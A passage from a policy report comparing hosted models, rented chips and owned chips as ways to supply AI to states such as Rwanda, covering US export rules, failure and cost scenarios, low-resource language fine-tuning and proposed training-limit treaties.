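BIS has not clearly settled the question. The closest evidence is a passage from the rule's introduction, quoted by Holland & Knight, that extends the licence requirement to data centres whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries. "Providing" a model could mean delivering a finished model for the buyer to run, or answering the buyer's requests. Jones Day's *United States Imposes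 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) leave the same doubt. The first refers to remote access used "to train or supply models", and the second describes customers that train or supply models for a restricted end user.

The rule appears to cover inference on rented chips, because it includes an exemption for recommendation systems. A shop that runs such a system is using a finished model, and it would not need an exemption if the rule covered only training. According to A&O Shearman, the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so it doesn't cover chatbots. But the exemption doesn't make clear whether the Shanghai bank is using chips when it buys answers from someone else.

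Even if it is, somebody has to convert answers into TPP. If the Singapore company runs its service on 1,000 H100s and restricted customers send 5 percent of the requests, their share is 50 chips, or about 0.8 million TPP. If the whole cluster counts because any of its chips might answer those requests, the figure is 15.8 million, which is over the threshold. None of the law firms describes a method for choosing between these figures. On the wording so far, a large endpoint that the Singapore company reserved for one Chinese customer would probably count and an ordinary API subscription probably would not, though a cautious operator may refuse such subscribers anyway. The rule leaves out answers from chips in the United States, but a government can still cut off hosted models in other ways, as happened in June.

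### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The November rule formally ended the Biden administration's broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's summary, the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have received chips under an exception. China, Russia and other embargoed countries would have received almost none. Every other country, including Rwanda, Egypt and South Africa, would have had a cap on its total computing power.

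BIS was to count each licensed delivery against the receiving country's allocation. A separate exception covered small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is more than twice the 2026 threshold, but the older figure limited what a buyer could receive, while the newer one limits what restricted customers can use. A data centre company could also apply to become a "validated end user", which would have let it import chips without a licence for each shipment. These companies' chips would not have counted against the country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

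BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists the conditions that validated companies would have had to follow. A company from the United States or an allied country with worldwide validation could have placed no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put at most 70,000 in Egypt, even if Egypt wanted to rent more.

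Every February and August, the company would have reported the chips in each of its facilities, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It would have had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit them. If the company broke the conditions, BIS could have revoked its status in one country or worldwide and refused it more chips. Companies from the middle group could have held the status only under an arrangement between their government and Washington, and BIS could have revoked the status if either government ended the arrangement. Egypt could therefore have lost its supply of new chips over a diplomatic dispute, even if its data centres had followed every condition.

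#### The line between training and use

The rule treated training advanced models differently from using them, a distinction that matters to a supplier worried about nonproliferation. A validated company needed permission to train an advanced model outside the allied countries, or to rent out chips for such training to a customer from outside those countries. "Advanced" meant a closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Neither API access to models nor renting out chips for inference needed permission. BIS promised not to restrict either unless it put equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

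The threshold still allowed a lot of other training. A customer could fine-tune one of these advanced models with up to 25 percent of the computation used to train the original, or at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 25 times the 10^24 FLOP at which some proposed treaties would begin to restrict training. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would need more than two and a half years to use up this allowance. The condition therefore limited the building of rivals to the leading models, and a supplier that wanted a recipient to give up all dangerous training would have to set a much lower threshold. A provider would also have had to distinguish training from inference on its customers' chips, which is difficult for small jobs.

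The November 2026 rule instead depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they use, and it applies to inference as well as training. A Rwandan university could rent 2,000 H100s and train any model it liked without needing a licence under the new data-centre control, while a Chinese hospital chain might need one even to run a model that answers patients' questions. In this respect, the new rule is less restrictive for states outside the embargoed group, but the old one gave them a useful written assurance that the United States would not restrict ordinary use of models.

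#### The six-month test

The conditions also protected model weights from theft. For each interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, the company had to work out how fast data needed to leave for the interface to work, and cap the transfer rate there. If someone could extract the weights through the interface within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-secured API, such as one for inference or fine-tuning.

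Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit for a one-terabyte model is roughly 63 kilobytes a second. The Rwandan health service imagined earlier would send out about 70, slightly over the limit. The test would not have shut down or slowed the service, because a hosted model already works through an API of the permitted kind, but it would have ruled out broader forms of access, such as letting ministry engineers log in to the machines that store the weights. The test thus fits large public services fairly well, but it relies on the API to withstand theft once the traffic is too heavy for the speed limit to protect the weights.

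None of this had practical effect. Companies were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025 and with the six-month test in January 2026. But in May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. Although the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, no company's experience can show whether the line between training and inference would have worked.

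### How fast does each arrangement fail?

The three arrangements differ both in how quickly a provider can stop the service and in what the state still has the next day.

| Arrangement | How fast the provider can stop it | Notice in the main American case | What the state still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Minutes | About 90 minutes, June 2026 | Its prompts, test cases and training examples |
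| Rented chips | Minutes, by closing the account | 90 days for existing services, November 2026 | Any weights and data that it copied elsewhere |
| Chips in the state's custody | The provider has no switch; it can withhold parts, updates and new chips | No order to stop | Working chips, until they fail |

A cloud company can close an account as fast as Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. The government chose to give long notice in November, and a future order might not include it. The new rule lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a named company by letter, and the June order against Anthropic was such a letter. The 90 days also apply to the data centre, which may drop a risky customer much sooner. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems can reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of the chips that secure its loans. A bank could therefore press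 the operator to drop the customer before the deadline.

A ministry should still be able to recover more easily from losing rented chips than from losing a hosted model, because it can keep a copy of the weights. If it has an up-to-date copy of its Kinyarwanda model, it can run the same model on another company's machines without retesting the medical advice from the beginning. It still has to find those machines, and if an operator loses its licence for hundreds of chips, many customers may be looking for replacements at once. A small reserve contract with a second provider would therefore be worth having.

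A state that owns its chips doesn't face a sudden stop of this kind. A supplier that wants to cut it off has to wait for the hardware to wear out or fall behind, which could take years. Ownership is therefore the most secure arrangement against a short dispute. If Washington restricted exports for 18 days, as long as Fable 5 was offline, a ministry running its own servers might not be affected unless a part broke.

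### Permission to run the chips

The law can forbid a state to use chips that still work. Under American export regulations, nobody may use, sell, finance or service an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. According to Mondaq, the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied this rule in May 2025 to Huawei's Ascend chips, which the bureau believes were made with American technology and without the necessary licences. Using them anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules. If a middleman smuggled Nvidia chips to a ministry, the same ban would apply once the ministry learned of the smuggling.

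BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) does not require genuine data-centre operators to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips supplied to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But this assurance lasts only "until further notice", so BIS evidently thinks it could order operators to stop. The chips would still work after such an order, and the ministry would have to decide whether to obey it.

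A government might refuse to comply with an American order, since American officials can't enter a building in Kigali to unplug a server and the state's own courts may not recognise the order. But the state also depends on companies that have more to lose. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million for selling Huawei sensors and software from outside the United States. A European server repair firm, a bank or a distributor of spare parts would notice a case like that. Refusing is therefore most practical for a ministry whose own staff can maintain the machines.

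### How chips run down without support

American controls on other equipment give some idea of how a slow cutoff works. In August 2025 BIS ended licence-free deliveries to several foreign-owned chip factories in China. It gave the owners 120 days to get licences and said it would let them keep the factories running, but not expand them or upgrade their technology. A supplier could similarly allow replacement parts for a national AI cluster but refuse better chips. The cluster would still serve the same clinics, while rivals bought newer hardware. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so a state limited to H100s would need more than three of them, and the electricity to run them, to match each B300.

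The Belarusian airline Belavia faced a harsher version of this problem. It had the aircraft but needed American authorisation to maintain them, which BIS granted for certain planes in September 2025. Airliners are more exposed to such restrictions than servers, because they land in other countries and their parts have to meet strict safety standards. A server can stay in one room for years, and engineers can repair it with parts from other machines.

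How long that works depends on how often chips fail. If 5 percent fail beyond repair each year, a cluster of 758 has about 586 left after five years. At 10 percent a year, it has about 448. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and dust, heat and unstable power could make them higher. A large cluster would lose capacity gradually, and the ministry could reserve what remains for urgent work.

A small installation is more fragile. With eight chips and the same 5 percent rate, there is about a one in three chance that at least one fails within a year. If the ministry's model needs all eight, a single failure stops it until someone replaces the chip or switches to a smaller model. On average, about two of the eight would fail in five years, so a ministry could cover much of the risk by buying two or three spares at the start, while it still has permission to import them. It would also need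 spare power supplies, memory, fans and network equipment, because a failure in any of these can stop the whole machine.

The chips also depend on drivers and other programs from their maker, and the November rule covers software and technology associated with the chips as well as the hardware. Without updates, the ministry could keep running its current model on its current software, but known security flaws would stay unfixed, and a new open-weight model might not run. Improved models might still help if they do more with the same computing power and remain compatible. The ministry should keep offline copies of the drivers, the model and the instructions for rebuilding the system, and have its own engineers practise rebuilding it from them.

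## What can a state adapt or build under each arrangement, and at what cost?

A ministry that owns its chips and has engineers to maintain them can keep a model running for years, but the model is of little use if it works poorly in the language patients speak. Ten languages supply roughly 90 percent of the text that models are trained on, and the other 7,000 or so supply the rest. A ministry that wants a good assistant in Kinyarwanda can write better instructions for an existing model, give it local documents to consult, fine-tune it, or train a new one.

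| Method | With a hosted model | With rented or owned chips | Who sets the safety rules | Who keeps the adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Whoever runs the model | No new weights |
| Retrieval from local documents | Yes | Yes | Whoever runs the model | No new weights |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | If the provider offers it | Not needed | Provider | Provider |
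| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | No | Yes, within the model's licence | State | State |
| Training a new model | No | Yes, with enough chips | State | State |

### Prompting and retrieval

A prompt is the text that a program sends to the model along with the user's question. Tulu, a language of southern India with over two million speakers and very little text online, shows how much a prompt alone can do. Models asked for Tulu tend to answer in Kannada, a related language with far more text. Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, wrote a prompt of about 2,800 tokens to prevent this. It contains grammar rules, 10 to 15 example exchanges, a list of 50 Kannada words to avoid, and an instruction to check the answer before replying.

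The researchers tried the prompt on three models with 100 test questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 25 percent for grammar when the prompt only asked for Tulu and 85 percent with the full prompt. GPT-4o rose from 20 to 82 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B from 15 to 78, so the method works under either arrangement. When they put wrong grammar rules in the prompt, Gemini's score fell to 38 percent, which suggests that the model was using the rules it was given.

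The scores may be somewhat too high, because the program that marked the grammar used the same rules as the prompt. Three native speakers, who had also helped to write the rules, rated the answers 3.6 out of 5 for fluency and found that they sounded translated. The test covered basic conversation, which is much easier than explaining a dose of medicine.

A long prompt also adds to the cost of every question. If Rwanda's health workers asked 280,000 questions a day, a 2,800-token prompt would add about $3,900 to the $7,300 daily bill for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

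With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in the ministry's own documents and adds them to the prompt. The assistant can then follow Rwanda's treatment guidelines, and staff can update its information by replacing a file. Retrieval doesn't improve the model's Kinyarwanda, and the search program must also be able to handle Kinyarwanda. If the model is hosted, the provider also receives the passages.

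### Fine-tuning at home and abroad

A ministry that uses a provider's fine-tuning service needs no AI chips of its own and few engineers. But the provider keeps the resulting weights and decides which models customers may fine-tune. It may exclude its strongest models, because fine-tuning can weaken their safeguards.

A state with chips can change an open-weight model itself. In Tajikistan, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (*Soro*, 2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 into an assistant for schools. They trained it first on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, then on 40,000 example questions and answers in the style of a teacher.

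To save computing, they used a method called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's large tables of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training mostly changes B and A. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers. If B is 5,000 by 64 and A is 64 by 5,000, together they hold 640,000, less than 3 percent as many.

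The larger version of Soro has 27 billion weights. Training it took eight Nvidia H200 chips for about two days and then one chip for another 16 hours, or about 400 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1,200. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, the training used less than a thousandth of 10^24 FLOP, a tiny amount by the standards of arms control.

On six sets of multiple-choice questions in Tajik, Soro averaged 63.8 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for the Gemma model of the same size. For a smaller version, with 12 billion weights, the average rose from 50.4 to 58.2 percent. Teachers reported that Soro saved them time, though it sometimes made mistakes about regional geography and recent changes to local institutions. Liashkov and colleagues suggest adding retrieval to reduce these errors.

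The team had more trouble finding enough text than finding the chips. They scanned or transcribed school textbooks and used a hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to translate English material and write the 40,000 examples. Native speakers then checked a sample of several hundred. A state may therefore need access to a hosted model to build its own, and a contract that forbids training on the hosted model's outputs could block a harmless project like this one.

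*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for medicine in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The project translated English medical questions and answers, used them to fine-tune Gemma 4 and Llama 3 models, and tested the models on translated American medical licensing exams. A health ministry that did the same would still need its own doctors to write test cases, because an exam for American doctors covers little of what a nurse should do in a clinic with few drugs and no laboratory.

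The state keeps the weights it has adapted, but the original developer's licence still applies. Alibaba, for example, releases a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. That restriction might apply to a private contractor that runs the ministry's app.

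The state also becomes responsible for safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, sent each of several models 750 disguised requests for harmful answers. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 15.6 percent of them. Thai and Nordic models that developers built from it did so two to three times as often, so training a model in a new language can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. The Tajik team runs a separate filter on Soro's answers, and a ministry could do the same, but it would have to build and test the filter in Kinyarwanda.

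### Training a new model

Training from scratch gives a state control over everything the model learns, but it doesn't solve the shortage of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text for each weight, so the Tajik team's 1.9 billion tokens would suit a model with about 95 million weights, almost 300 times smaller than Soro. A larger model would have to learn mainly from other languages, as Gemma already has.

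Training a new model is also far more expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cluster of 758 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take about seven months to do that much computation. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $12 million, excluding failed experiments, data and salaries. Eight H100s would take almost 60 years. For a health assistant, a new model seems a poor use of money compared with the $1,200 run in Tajikistan, though a state may want one for other reasons, such as independence from foreign developers.

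### Do national models serve local people better?

Much of the case for local models assumes that they understand a country better than foreign models do. Chae and colleagues tested this in six languages, with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each, taken from citizenship tests, school and civil service exams, and similar sources. They asked each question five times and averaged the results. The table compares models from the country or region with GPT-4o, which was then a leading hosted model.

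| Language | National or regional model | Its score (%) | GPT-4o's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 95.1 |

Only the Chinese model won, though the comparison puts the Thai and Nordic models at a disadvantage because they are very small, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the Thai and Nordic models also scored about a point lower in their own languages than Llama 3 8B, the model they were adapted from. Soro gained eight points from a similar process, so local training can work well or fail, and a ministry can't tell which without testing the model in its own language.

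Fifteen native speakers also judged longer answers. For cultural fit in Korean, they rated GPT-4o higher at answering questions (4.8 out of 5, against 4.3 for HyperClovaX) and HyperClovaX higher at continuing a passage from a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3). With so few judges, neither difference means much.

A newer and larger experiment helps explain why local models can disappoint. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on questions in 13 languages and on the same questions in English. Some questions were about local culture and others about general subjects. They estimated each model's ability, θ, by treating its chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty b as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

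On general subjects, the models were consistently better in English. The gap averaged 1.22 in Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest resources. A gap that large means a model that answers half of a set of questions correctly in English would get about 23 percent right in those languages. On questions about local culture, the gap was only 0.27, equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to 43. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 0.95 difference between the gaps as a sign that models can reach local knowledge more easily through the local language, but that their weak grasp of the language hides this advantage.

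If that is right, a model may already contain a good deal of information about Rwanda that it can't express well in Kinyarwanda, and improving its Kinyarwanda could make that information easier to get. The local advantage was also larger for Chinese, Emirati and French models in their home languages, which suggests that regional training helps. But for the languages with the least text, translating a question into English still gives slightly better results on average. None of the 13 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, so the ministry would have to repeat the comparison in Kinyarwanda.

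Translation tests have given mixed results on how well hosted models handle such languages. *Nsanku* (2026) compared 19 models on Ghanaian languages. The best averaged 26.88, the median model about 13.67, and the best open-weight model, from the Kimi K2 family, 20.87. No model was both accurate and consistent across languages. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), by contrast, four leading models preserved the meaning of medical texts about equally well in all eight languages, including ones with few resources. They scored between 0.937 and 0.976 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. But a translation can score well and still contain a wrong dose, so clinical staff would have to check the translations.

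A ministry would do best to start with the strongest hosted model it can get, write a few hundred test questions with local nurses, and fine-tune an open-weight model only if it might outperform the hosted one on those questions.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raw compute is worth more to a state if the models it can download are nearly as good as the hosted ones. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. In July the British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* cites figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka showing that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro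 in November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December, his figures had Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337.

These averages may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The gap also varies by subject. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a test of computer tasks, 65.7 to 58.2, but behind it on very hard academic questions, 39.4 to 65.8.

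A bigger problem for most states is that they can't run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 when compressed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the compressed weights takes 18 chips, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that the best open models trailed the closed leader by only a few points on one index, but the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 below. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate this weakness.

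For the triage app, a lag of a few months probably matters less than the quality of the Kinyarwanda. According to @IT's summary, RedMonk analysts think open-weight models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026. The same progress should make a supplier more worried about misuse. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. A state with enough chips to run that model could do the same without training anything.

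### What does a million tokens cost?

Providers charge for hosted models by the token, while chips cost the same whether anyone uses them or not. To compare the two:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens it serves in an hour

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $3 an hour and can serve 3.6 million input and output tokens combined in that time. The real speed depends heavily on the model. If the chip is busy 80 percent of the time, it serves 2.88 million tokens an hour at $1.04 per million. At 10 percent, it serves 360,000 tokens an hour and the cost rises to $8.33 per million.

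Prices for hosted models vary widely. With 1,000 tokens in each question and 700 in each answer, GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $15 per million tokens at its launch price, and the smaller Luna about $3. Mozilla found that a model about as good as the original GPT-4 now costs roughly $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years ago, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. To match that price, a chip that costs $3 an hour would have to serve 7.5 million tokens an hour, more than twice the speed assumed here. Large providers can charge so little partly because requests from many customers keep their chips busy at all hours.

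The next table applies these prices to a pilot with 500 health workers and a national service with 14,000. Each worker again asks 20 questions a day. The chips must handle all the questions in eight working hours and are idle at night. The salary of $40,000 a year for each of the five engineers is illustrative.

| Yearly cost | Pilot | National service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $95,000 | $2.7 million |
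| GPT-5.6 Luna | $19,000 | $530,000 |
| Hosted model at $0.40 per million tokens | $2,500 | $70,000 |
| Rented chips (1 for the pilot, 17 nationally) | $26,000 | $450,000 |
| Rented chips and five engineers | $230,000 | $650,000 |

In the pilot, the engineers cost far more than the chip. A hosted service also needs staff to build the app and check its answers, but not to keep servers running. Nationally, the chips and engineers together cost much less than Sol and slightly more than Luna, assuming the model is small enough to run at full speed on one chip. The three servers needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $630,000 a year regardless of use, not counting the engineers, and might not be fast enough for the whole country.

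The cheapest option is usually an open-weight model that somebody else hosts. It also makes the state less dependent on one company, because several providers can offer the same model and the state can keep a downloaded copy as a backup. However, the host can read the questions that ministries send to the model.

Language also affects the bill, because models split text into pieces called tokens, and use more of them for languages that are less common in their training data. Liashkov and colleagues measured 2.86 tokens per word in Tajik for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 1.75 in English. At the same price per token, a Tajik word costs about 63 percent more than an English one. Gemma 3 uses 2.38 tokens per Tajik word, which is one reason they chose it.

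A state that owns its chips pays for them upfront and then pays for electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so running it at that load for a year costs about $17,500 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling and a backup generator. That is modest compared with staff salaries, but the state eventually has to replace aging hardware.

### Connections to clinics and schools

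Tajikistan's experience shows that the choice of arrangement also depends on the network. The larger Soro runs on servers in the country and had no major outages during a pilot that grew from 30 schools to 100, but some teachers found it too slow for live lessons. The government wants to reach 500 schools by the end of 2026, many of them in places where the internet often fails. A central server can't reliably serve those schools, whether it is in Tajikistan or abroad.

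The team is therefore considering small models that run inside the schools. A compressed version of the 12-billion-weight Soro takes up 6.6 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It scored 56.5 percent on the Tajik tests, 1.7 points below the uncompressed version and well above the original Gemma. Clinics could use similar machines to keep a basic assistant available when the connection fails, but somebody would have to update and repair hundreds of them.

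Dennis and colleagues point out that people without computers or reliable internet access will gain less from AI. They consider investment in basic digital infrastructure a promising, low-risk form of aid that donors could begin immediately. Such investment helps a recipient under every arrangement and gives suppliers little reason to worry about the recipient training dangerous models.

### Do chips help a country without engineers?

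Sceptics of hardware aid argue that chips bring little without skilled people, and the choices of large companies seem to support this. Business Standard reports Mozilla figures in which 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 percent open ones, though the open ones were nearly as capable. Mozilla attributes the preference mainly to the work of deploying and managing a model. A health ministry usually has less money than a large company to hire people for that work.

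Supporters of hardware aid reply that engineers learn these skills only where they have chips to work with. They are partly right. With a hosted model, people can learn to write prompts, collect text and test answers, but they can't learn to rescue a failed training run or repair a server. The Tajik team learned a great deal from a project that used eight chips for a few days.

But the same example shows that a country can start small. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine open-weight models with at most 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned some of them on the equivalent of a single low-cost Nvidia L4 chip. Before fine-tuning, the best model answered 75.7 percent of 1,085 multiple-choice questions correctly. Models this small may be poor at Kinyarwanda, but students can learn the whole process on them.

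A large cluster is a much riskier way to train engineers. At $3 an hour each, 758 chips cost about $20 million a year. If they are busy only 10 percent of the time, the idle hours cost about $18 million, enough to pay 450 engineers at the salary assumed above. The shortage of skilled people is therefore a strong argument against starting with a national cluster, though not against giving a university a few servers.

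For *Computing Commons* (2025), Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about publicly funded computing. They advise governments to plan hardware and skills together. One option they describe, which India uses, is a voucher for time on a commercial cloud. Vouchers suit researchers and small firms, but they can subsidise the big cloud companies and leave the country dependent on them. With vouchers, a state with few engineers avoids paying for idle chips. The government could buy hardware once its researchers regularly keep, say, 50 rented chips busy, and by then it would also know which researchers can run a cluster.

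## Which arrangement suits an agreement in which a state gives up training?

A state that buys hardware slowly, as its researchers need it, can still decide to train larger models later. Under an agreement to give up training, it would give up that option in return for AI from abroad. Rwanda, for example, might promise never to train a model above a certain size, and a supplier state would promise to provide AI for Rwanda's clinics, schools and ministries. Even a small country's promise has some value, because a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which one draft treaty would forbid training, costs only about $2.1 million at $3 per chip-hour.

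The supplier can't get Rwanda to give up training by offering only what Rwanda can already buy, such as an ordinary API account or time on rented chips. It has to offer something more, such as models that aren't on general sale. Alternatively, supplier states can agree to withhold what anyone can now buy from states that don't join, so that a state joins partly to avoid losing access.

### What the proposals offer

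*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from outsiders. The benefits are mostly services: subsidised use of leading models, help with adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, local capacity-building, and cash. Recipients would choose among these and help write the terms from the start. Chips matter mainly because access to them depends on membership. The coalition could expel a state that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a state could keep after defecting, such as computing power and model weights.

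In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a plan that uses chips as the main reward. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new agency would set safety standards for training the most advanced models, and only states that met them could import advanced chips in large numbers. Belfield expects the threat of losing chips to work because each generation goes out of date within years or even months, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. In a separate project, the United States, its allies and leading companies would train models together. Participating countries would use the models through a central API, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights.

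Neither plan requires members to stop training, as long as they regulate it well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a draft treaty that forbids anyone to train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or to train an existing one further with more than 10^23. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but within these limits need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely.

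Members may buy and own chips under this draft, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Non-members can't buy chips, though they could rent monitored ones in member states unless the coalition banned that too. The draft doesn't guarantee members the use of each other's models, and a clause on testing lets a model's owner decide whether to grant that access. In an online post about the treaty, MIRI suggests attracting members by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

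The limits would leave a health ministry a good deal of freedom. The Tajik team's fine-tuning of Soro took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP on eight chips, so a similar project would need neither permission nor a monitored building. A national clinic service could need monitoring, because the 17 chips estimated earlier would be just over the hardware threshold if they were H100s. The draft forbids members from splitting a cluster to escape monitoring.

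| Proposal | What a member gives up | Models | Chips | After a breach or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Unregulated development of the most advanced AI | Subsidised access and help with adaptation | Capacity reserved for running models; access to the chip market | Loses advanced hardware and software |
| Belfield | Unregulated development of the most advanced AI | API access or licensed weights for partners in the allied project | Large imports for states that meet the standards | Loses new chips |
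| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP | No promise | Allowed, with monitoring of larger clusters | On leaving, must hand over or disable its larger clusters |

The broader *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* from Oxford (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. Its abstract doesn't specify whether the technology transferred would be models, chips or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, a related list of recommendations from an Oxford workshop, leans towards models. It suggests offering datasets, models and APIs as public infrastructure, much as India did with digital payments.

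### The power to punish is also the power to coerce

Each of the two states has reason to worry about what the other will do after signing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise that suits a government today may not suit it in three years, and no outside authority can reliably make it keep its word.

With a hosted model, the supplier can punish a breach within minutes by closing the recipient's account. It can also close the account of a recipient that has kept every promise, or threaten to do so unless the recipient grants a mining contract or changes its vote at the United Nations. Some American policy advice openly treats access to AI as a bargaining tool. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends "using chips as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". A recipient can also lose access when nobody intends to pressure it, as foreign users did in June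 2026.

Chips delivered in advance protect the recipient from most of this but weaken the supplier's position. Once the chips are in Kigali, the supplier can refuse to send more but can't easily recover the ones it sent. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters. A government that has decided to break the treaty might ignore that rule too. The other members would then have to rely on sanctions or, as a last resort, on the sabotage and military strikes that the draft permits. Closing an account for a hosted model is much easier and less dangerous, so the recipient is more likely to believe a threat to do it.

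A state that holds chips could also finish a forbidden model sooner after deciding to cheat. The 758-chip cluster in the earlier examples could complete a forbidden run in about 39 days. A state with only hosted access would first have to obtain chips and somewhere to put them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. The delay could be shorter for a 758-chip cluster, which needs a much smaller building, but it would still give the supplier some time to notice and respond.

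The same cluster may look harmless on delivery but become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued for five years, the 758 chips could achieve in about four hours what takes them 39 days of training today. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts AI research partly for this reason. An agreement that limited training but allowed research to continue would have to keep lowering its threshold.

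#### Who decides that a state has cheated?

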